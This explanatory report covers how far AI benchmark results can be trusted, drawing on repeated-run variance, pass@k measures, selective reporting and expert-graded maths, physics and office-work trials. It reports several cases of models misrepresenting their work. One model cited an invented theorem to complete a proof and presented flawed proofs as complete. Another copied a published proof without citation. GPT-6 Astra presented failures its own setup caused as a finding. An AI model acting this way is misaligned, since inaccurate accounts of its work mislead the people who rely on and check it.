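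A small test can also give stable results. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests how well models operate particle physics software, reports five runs of ten systems on 28 tasks. The standard deviation between runs averaged 1.3 points, because most tasks had the same outcome each time. The paper still advises against ranking one system above another when their scores differ by only one or two tasks.

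At the other extreme, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes 23 runs of one system on a 95-task test of using software tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If each task had independently had a 69% chance of success, the standard deviation would have been 4.7 points. An AI judge marked the answers and drew up new marking criteria each time, so some of the variation came from the marking.

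Stability can also differ between models on the same test. *When Elo Lies* (2026) reports ratings from three runs on the same programming contests. MiniMax-M2 was rated 1832, 1503 and 1483, while Kimi K2's ratings stayed between 1919 and 1948. Testers therefore need to rerun at least part of the test for each model to find out whether its result is stable.

### One success or ten

Repeated runs can support two different claims about a model. One is that it succeeds at least once in k independent attempts. The probability of this, usually called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance of success on each attempt. The other claim is that the model succeeds in all k attempts, which has a probability of only pᵏ.

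| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | Over 99.99% | 35% |
| 99% | Over 99.99% | 90% |

The right measure depends on whether failures are caught. If Lean checks ten attempted proofs and a mathematician needs only one that passes, the right measure is the chance of at least one success. If a company lets a model process ten refunds unchecked, all ten need to be right. A claim that a model is reliable therefore needs the all-k measure. A model that succeeds 90% of the time will probably fail at least once in ten attempts.

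We can't calculate either measure from an average score alone. A system that always solves the same 70% of tasks and never solves the rest will succeed in all ten runs on 70% of tasks. A system with a 70% chance on every task will succeed in all ten runs on only about 3% of them, but will almost certainly solve every task at least once. Zhou and colleagues' programming models were closer to the first system, since they usually passed a problem every time or not at all. An evaluator who wants the all-k figure has to run each problem at least k times and count the successes. Even ten successes in ten runs of one problem are consistent with a substantial failure rate.

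The choice of measure can change the verdict on a training method. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared two trained models with their starting models on AIME 2024:

| Model | Gain with one attempt | Gain with at least one success in five | Gain with at least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 9.0 points | 0.6 points | 0.2 points |
| s1.1-7B | 5.7 points | 10.9 points | 13.5 points |

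DeepScaleR's training improved reliability: the model succeeded more often on problems that the starting model could already solve occasionally. The last column alone doesn't show this improvement. The training of s1.1-7B also increased the number of problems the model could solve at all.

### Choosing what to report

Variation between runs and settings gives researchers many scores to choose from. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) describes 44 ways a reported result can mislead, mostly forms of contamination, cherrypicking or misreporting. Cherrypicking means choosing the runs, settings or comparisons that make a system look good. Misreporting means describing the system or its results misleadingly, for example by giving a single run without error bars or leaving out unfavourable studies. A smaller group of practices, called amplifiers, makes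 the others more harmful. One amplifier is crediting a system with success that depended on a person's guidance, as with the horse Clever Hans.

Leech and colleagues distinguish two kinds of cherrypicking, "hacking" and "nerfing". Hacking means choosing the test, the subset of questions, the prompt or the software after seeing the results. Nerfing means weakening the competition, for instance by spending less effort on a rival model's settings. The low starting scores in the reinforcement-learning papers had the same effect as nerfing, whether or not anyone intended it. Leech and colleagues say that many of these practices could be accidental, and that they don't know how common the practices are.

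Reporting only the best of several runs can make a model appear to have improved when it hasn't. The DeepSeek starting model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The best of ten runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a team that ran this model ten times and published the best score would report about 36%. That is almost as high as the 37.0% that DeepScaleR averaged over ten runs after further training.

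Company announcements from 2024 show milder forms of selection. Chan's examples in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* include Anthropic's comparison of Claude 3 Opus with GPT-4's scores from a year earlier. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo, which did better than Opus on more than half of the benchmarks both had taken. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on a broad knowledge test when it wrote out its reasoning, but compared this with the scores of rivals that hadn't done so. Under the same conditions as the rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. OpenAI disclosed in a caption how GPT-4o had answered, but not that the others had answered differently. Chan doesn't conclude that readers should ignore such announcements, because the individual figures are almost always accurate and a large gap is still good evidence that one model is better.

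### Models that outsiders can't test

Disclosing every setting is of limited use if nobody else can run the model. Leech and colleagues list lack of access as its own problem, alongside hiding a model's full reasoning text, withholding the settings and changing a model without announcing it. Google, for example, advertised Gemini Ultra's scores while only selected partners could use it. Similarly, the model behind OpenAI's October manuscripts is unreleased, so outsiders can check the proofs but can't rerun it on the 4,000 problems to see whether it would solve the same ones.

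A company can also change a model without renaming it. Leech and colleagues cite a dataset covering 63 commercial AI services, more than 60% of which showed substantial changes in performance over time. If a later test gives a different score, outsiders may not know whether the original score was wrong or the company has changed the model. The March 2026 retest of Apple's arithmetic problems avoided this problem because the testers could still use GPT-4o as it was in 2024.

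Companies eventually withdraw old model versions, sometimes within months. In May and June 2026, Sarkar asked eight models to list the rules and conditions in various prompts, and measured how far each model's lists agreed from run to run (*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, 2026). By 17 August, the provider had withdrawn four of the eight. These were open models, so someone with a copy could still run them on other hardware, but that would be a new setup. If a closed model were withdrawn, even that would be impossible.

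Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs, which made it possible to check the study without the models. Comparing them with the correct lists showed that one Mistral model was slightly more consistent than another but less accurate. Sarkar also recalculated the consistency ranking many times, using a different random selection of the prompts each time. The least consistent model came last in 99% of the recalculations, but each of the top two kept its place in only 68%, so the original table had identified the least consistent model but not the most consistent one.

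Published outputs also let other people find marking errors, recalculate error bars and try different scoring rules. If Apple had published its results for each question, Długosz and colleagues could have reanalysed its study without rerunning 20 models. Another team can use published prompts and settings to test a newer model on the same questions, and complete logs like those First Proof publishes can reveal human help. None of this material provides new runs of the original model, which researchers would need to answer questions the original study didn't test.

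Sarkar ran into this limit with two other groups of models. In an earlier version of the study, Sarkar had called DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models structurally inaccessible because requests to them had mostly failed. Sarkar later noticed that the testing program timed out after 60 seconds and recorded any slower answer as a connection failure. Models that reason at length before answering could easily take longer than that. Sarkar withdrew the claim but could not retest the models with a longer timeout, because the provider had by then retired them.

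## Expert-graded trials on unpublished problems and real work

A program can grade a Blocksworld plan or an arithmetic answer, so researchers can repeat such tests thousands of times. Research proofs and office reports usually need expert graders, who are expensive, so these trials are small. But experts can notice what a grading program would miss, such as a borrowed argument or an invented citation.

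### The safeguards in First Proof's second batch

First Proof's second batch, in June 2026, was supervised and formally graded, unlike the first. According to Nature, it was the first test of its kind to combine research-level questions, problems that weren't in the training data, and formal grading by mathematicians. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

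| Step | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Mathematicians contribute ten results with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages, and keep them away from AI services that store users' data | Contamination |
| A specialist referees each human proof | Unclear problems and false results |
| Contributors try their problems on existing models | Problems that a model can solve by a standard method or by finding a nearby proof |
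| Contributors state in advance how their proof works and how new and difficult it is | Hindsight about what the problem required |
| First Proof runs every system on its own cloud servers, with 24 hours and one attempt at each problem | Human hints and choosing between attempts |
| Editors give each solution a random animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger | Favouritism towards a company or team |
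| Two or three specialists grade each solution | Persuasive mistakes and one reader's oversights |
| First Proof publishes the solutions, referee reports, costs and logs | Selective reporting and hidden help |

Referees gave each solution one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as a pass. To separate minor from major revisions, referees asked whether they would trust a specialist to repair the error without checking the repair. A correct and comprehensible proof passed no matter how bad its writing or citations were. In their summaries, the editors mention some disagreements between neighbouring grades, but none about whether a solution should pass.

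Trying the problems on existing models made the set harder than a random sample of research problems. In April the contributors tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes, and none solved any of the final ten problems. The tests removed only two candidates, one because it followed immediately from a published result and the other because a model found a paper from which the result followed quickly.

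The screening also affected the systems unequally. One of them, Princeton's Momus, ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had failed on all ten problems in the screening. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wasn't screened, because OpenAI didn't offer it without storing users' data.

The contributors' statements show that human effort is a poor guide to which problems models can solve. Larry Guth had spent a third of his working time for about two weeks on Problem 4, and every system failed on it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy reported four or five months of serious effort on the project that led to Problem 6, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved for $11.

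### Six passes or seven

| System | Main model | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Total passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 4 | 6 | $3,186 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | (no harness) | 2 | 3 | 5 | $117 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 5 | $4,799 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 1 | 1 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. The best solutions to two others needed major revisions, and graders rejected all four systems' solutions to Problem 4.

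ProofCouncil produced nothing for Problem 6, because errors from OpenAI's service lasted longer than the harness was set to wait. This probably explains why sources report different scores for it. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, gave the best system "six or seven" out of ten. In October, First Proof announced that ProofCouncil had solved nine problems, two more than in the previous batch, which implies seven in June.

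Crediting ProofCouncil with Problem 6 is reasonable if we want to know what it can do. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved that problem alone, and ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT on the other nine. ChatGPT's solution to Problem 6 also came from a separate retry. But the referees passed only six of ProofCouncil's solutions, so a user wouldn't have had the seventh proof that day. Momus's score may also be too low, because its developers found signs that timeouts had corrupted at least four calls.

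Of the two harnesses built on GPT-5.5 Pro, ProofCouncil passed two problems that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed, while the UCLA harness passed the same five problems as ChatGPT at 41 times the cost. About 60% of ProofCouncil's cost came from the three problems it answered but failed, including $951 for Problem 4.

One of ProofCouncil's passes, on Problem 3, was for a partial answer. The task is to find every p for which a weighted average of independent yes-or-no events, each with probability p, is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights. Nobody knows the full answer, so a test with an answer key couldn't have used this problem. The contributors had used a link to an old conjecture about sums to prove that every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ works. ProofCouncil did not find that link, but it proved the inequality for some much larger values, such as p = 1/k for any whole number k, and found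 counterexamples for others. The referees judged the mathematics correct and new.

### Borrowed, invented and new arguments

In 2025 the mathematician Richard Schwartz published a proof that a strip of paper can form a Möbius band, a loop with a half twist, only if it is more than √3 times as long as it is wide. The conjecture had been open for almost 50 years. In his Problem 2, he asks for a similar result about surfaces made of triangles that can stretch and shrink. The published theorem doesn't apply to these surfaces, but its proof can be adapted. Schwartz wrote in advance that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, but someone who didn't know it might work on the problem for years.

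Three systems solved Problem 2, all by translating Schwartz's proof. ProofCouncil followed parts of his paper line by line, down to the labels T, B, D and H, without citing it. The referees passed the solution because the mathematics was correct, but thought a journal would probably reject a human author who did the same.

These systems did what Schwartz expected of the graduate student, though someone who saw only the passing grades might think they had done the equivalent of years of work. Adapting the proof to a different kind of surface took some reasoning, but the central idea came from Schwartz. The second half of ProofCouncil's solution was more original, and the example it built from six triangles surprised the referees.

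ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 4 was much worse. It cited Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth for a theorem that was essentially the result it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem. The rest of the proof was a trivial deduction. All three referees noticed the problem, but a reader who trusted the citation might have accepted the proof.

The rules may have encouraged this. OpenAI had told the model, in a prompt it supplied, not to return "until a complete proof is achieved", and an admitted failure scored no better than a false proof. ProofCouncil made some real progress on Problem 4 and stated clearly that it hadn't proved the result. The graders rejected both answers, although ProofCouncil's would be far more useful to a mathematician.

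Problem 5 provides the best evidence of reasoning. It concerns an equation for heat spreading along a rod, with random noise and an extra push wherever the temperature is exactly zero. The contributors asked whether such a system can have more than one long-run statistical equilibrium. They had needed four to five weeks and expertise from different specialities to prove that it can't. ProofCouncil proved it for $313, and all three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. Its proof used a known tool, the stochastic sewing lemma, in a different way from the contributors and included a stronger intermediate result. The system couldn't have copied the contributors' proof, which was unpublished, and the difference between the two arguments makes a leak very unlikely.

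ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also presented its proof of Problem 5 as complete. But the key step relied on a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate. The referees also found that AI solutions often explained routine steps in great detail and hurried over the most difficult ones.

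### The third batch

First Proof tested five systems on ten new problems in October 2026, this time with human proofs of up to 12 pages. About 30 referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, again without knowing which system wrote each answer. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models each system used, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* gives all five scores.

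| System | Models | Correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, GPT-6 Astra and three others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | (no harness) | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

ProofCouncil cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra $36, both well below the June figures. ProofCouncil's lead may not be due entirely to its harness, because it could also call Astra Pro. MerLean solved fewer problems than Astra did alone, so a harness may also reduce the number of problems solved.

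The batch introduced negative scores for wrong answers, while an unanswered problem scored zero. Suppose a correct proof earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. A proof with probability p of being correct is then worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so a system should submit it only if p is above one half. Siege left five problems unanswered and got three of the other five right. Astra answered all ten and got seven right. Siege avoided some penalties by leaving problems unanswered, but there is no sign that its submissions were more reliable than Astra's.

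The referees judged the citations adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's ten solutions, compared with four of Astra's. The writing was still weak, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition.

Humanize was the first entrant to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. All its submissions had major errors, and the run cost about $2,000. The referees thought it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. First Proof treats this as evidence that open-weight models are far behind. That is plausible, but the result covers only one model in one harness. Humanize also ran without web search, unlike the three systems with the highest scores.

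### How much ten problems can show

If we treat each batch as a random sample, we can estimate a system's success rate on problems of the same kind. A common 95% interval includes every true rate p that lies close enough to the observed rate p̂:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

With ten problems, seven correct answers give a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 89%, and nine give about 60% to 98%. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed five in June, which gives an interval of 24% to 76%.

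These intervals overlap a great deal. ProofCouncil and Astra attempted the same ten problems, so it is better to compare them only on the problems that one solved and the other didn't. If ProofCouncil solved all of Astra's seven and two more, there are two such problems, and ProofCouncil solved both. But if each system were equally likely to be the one that solved each problem, this would happen a quarter of the time. ProofCouncil also did better than its main model in June, which makes a real advantage more likely.

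The evidence of progress between batches is weaker still. OpenAI's score rose from five correct answers to seven. If the true success rate had been 60% both times, the difference between the two scores would have had a standard deviation of √(2 × 10 × 0.6 × 0.4), or 2.2 problems. The rise could easily have been chance, although OpenAI's models almost certainly improved between June and October.

The problems also weren't random samples, and the problems, page limit and scoring all changed between batches. If organisers screen each new batch against the latest models, the problems get harder as the models improve, and scores can stay level despite progress. First Proof could make a fairer comparison by running ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on the October problems and giving its proofs to the same referees. Running Astra on the June problems would be less informative, because the solutions have been online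 since 10 June.

### Fifty calculations and a faulty answer key

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested models on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, from biological physics to black holes. They asked for answers that are easy to check and hard to guess, so they did not need referees. When the natural answer was a formula, they usually supplied values for the quantities in it and asked for a number.

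Contributors often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed the conditions. For example, one paper had studied a kind of black hole in five-dimensional spacetime, and the new problem is a similar calculation in four dimensions. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to solve it. Chandra and colleagues estimate that, before modern AI agents existed, other experts would have needed several days.

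Each model worked in a standard harness with no human hints. It had one run with web search and one without.

| Model | Correct with web search, out of 50 | Correct without, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra answered 49 problems correctly, at a cost of about $2.33 per problem. The formula above gives an interval of about 90% to 99.6% for this result. Its only failure with web search was on a problem asking for an equation that produces a given curve. No other model solved that problem, and Chandra and colleagues concede that the intended solution involves some play on the terms in the question.

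The changed conditions helped to expose copying. On the black hole problem, Gemini and GLM found the published formulas but didn't adapt them to four dimensions, so they got the wrong answer. Astra therefore needed more than recall to achieve its high score. But recall evidently helped, because many problems depend on detailed formulas from the literature and the models did almost as well without web search. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of that literature. Models could rederive some formulas, but at least one problem uses notation that a person couldn't understand without the original paper.

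At first, Chandra and colleagues marked Astra wrong on several more problems. When they consulted the contributors, they found subtle errors in the human solutions, and Astra's answer was right in each case. A perfect solver would score only 94% against an answer key with errors in three of 50 problems. As models approach perfect scores, errors in the key will account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes.

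Correcting a key in this way can also introduce a bias, because testers who recheck only the answers that differ from a model's will miss any errors the model shares with the key. Shared errors should be rare when the answer is an unguessable number. However, some contributors used AI tools to help solve their problems, so the key could contain mistakes that a model would also make. Rechecking a random sample of the matching answers would show how common this is.

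Marking only the final answer is also weak because a matching number doesn't establish that the argument behind it is valid, as *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, points out. This matters less in TheoPhysEval than it would in First Proof. A flawed derivation will seldom produce the unguessable numbers that TheoPhysEval requires. In First Proof, ChatGPT reached the right conclusion to Problem 4 using an invented theorem, because the problem stated the conclusion.

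GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of these physics problems and 70% of First Proof's October problems, while a pre-release version resolved 3% of Adamczewski and Bloom's open Erdős conjectures. The trials differed in both their marking rules and their problems. Chandra and colleagues describe the physics problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which the solver applies known techniques to extend an existing result. First Proof asked for problems that needed a nonstandard insight, and no human had solved the Erdős conjectures.

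### Epoch's own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether six models could do its staff's jobs by giving them 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The score was the share of an employee's marking criteria that the output met, and 100% meant Epoch would be happy to hand the task over (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, both averaging 65%.

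Epoch would have rejected or sent back every output, so the models' success rate on the tasks was zero, not 65%. The criteria that a model meets may also be the easier ones.

Different pass marks explain part of the contrast with First Proof. First Proof passes a proof that needs minor revisions, whereas Epoch counts work that needs revision as a failure. If First Proof had accepted only essentially flawless proofs in June, ProofCouncil and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro would each have scored two out of ten.

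In November Hong reported results for six newer models, whose work Epoch had again graded by hand. None met the employee standard, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number.

Models can tie on such an index while being good at different things. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee broke down the scores of the previous versions. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record in mathematics, but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. An index built from them may therefore miss the judgement that Epoch's work requires.

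Different strengths can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had tied on Epoch's tasks in October. The small number of tasks may have contributed. An average lead of 17 points across 11 tasks is 187 points in total, so large leads on three or four tasks would be enough to produce it.

Choosing different tasks can even reverse the models' ranking. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but called it bad at software engineering. Epoch's result is good evidence about which model Epoch should use, but much weaker evidence about which is better at office work in general.

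Epoch also removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Like First Proof's screening, this keeps the test difficult, but the average then understates how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

### From set problems to open-ended work

A set problem gives the solver information that open-ended work doesn't. Someone has already decided that the question is worth asking, found that it has an answer, and said what would count as one. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving theorems, but have no concrete proposal for testing that skill.

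Chandra and colleagues make a similar point about physics, where a researcher reaches a definite calculation only after building a theory and finding the right question to ask. In their experience, today's agents are poor at replacing a problem that is too hard with an easier one that is just as interesting. When asked for new problems, the agents concentrate on details that a person might find dull. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that they can't quantify these impressions and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

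Epoch's tests provide some evidence for this view. Models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Spotting the mistake was surely easier than many of the physics calculations that Astra got right, but the physics problems specified what to work out, while here Astra had to think to check whether its own setup had caused the result.

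In November, Hong found that models doing research tasks tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and struggle to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. More attempts won't help much with tasks like these if the model can't identify the best one.

It isn't clear whether models lack an ability that open-ended work requires or just don't apply abilities they have. Epoch could test this by repeating the pilot experiment and telling Astra to check whether the setup caused any failures. If Astra then found the problem, the missing step would be the prompt to check, which a person or a harness could supply.

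If a model succeeds on set problems, a researcher who can break a project into definite questions can delegate many of them to it. The researcher still has to check the answers, because small error rates compound. A model that gets each calculation right 98% of the time, independently of the others, has an 82% chance of getting ten in a row right.
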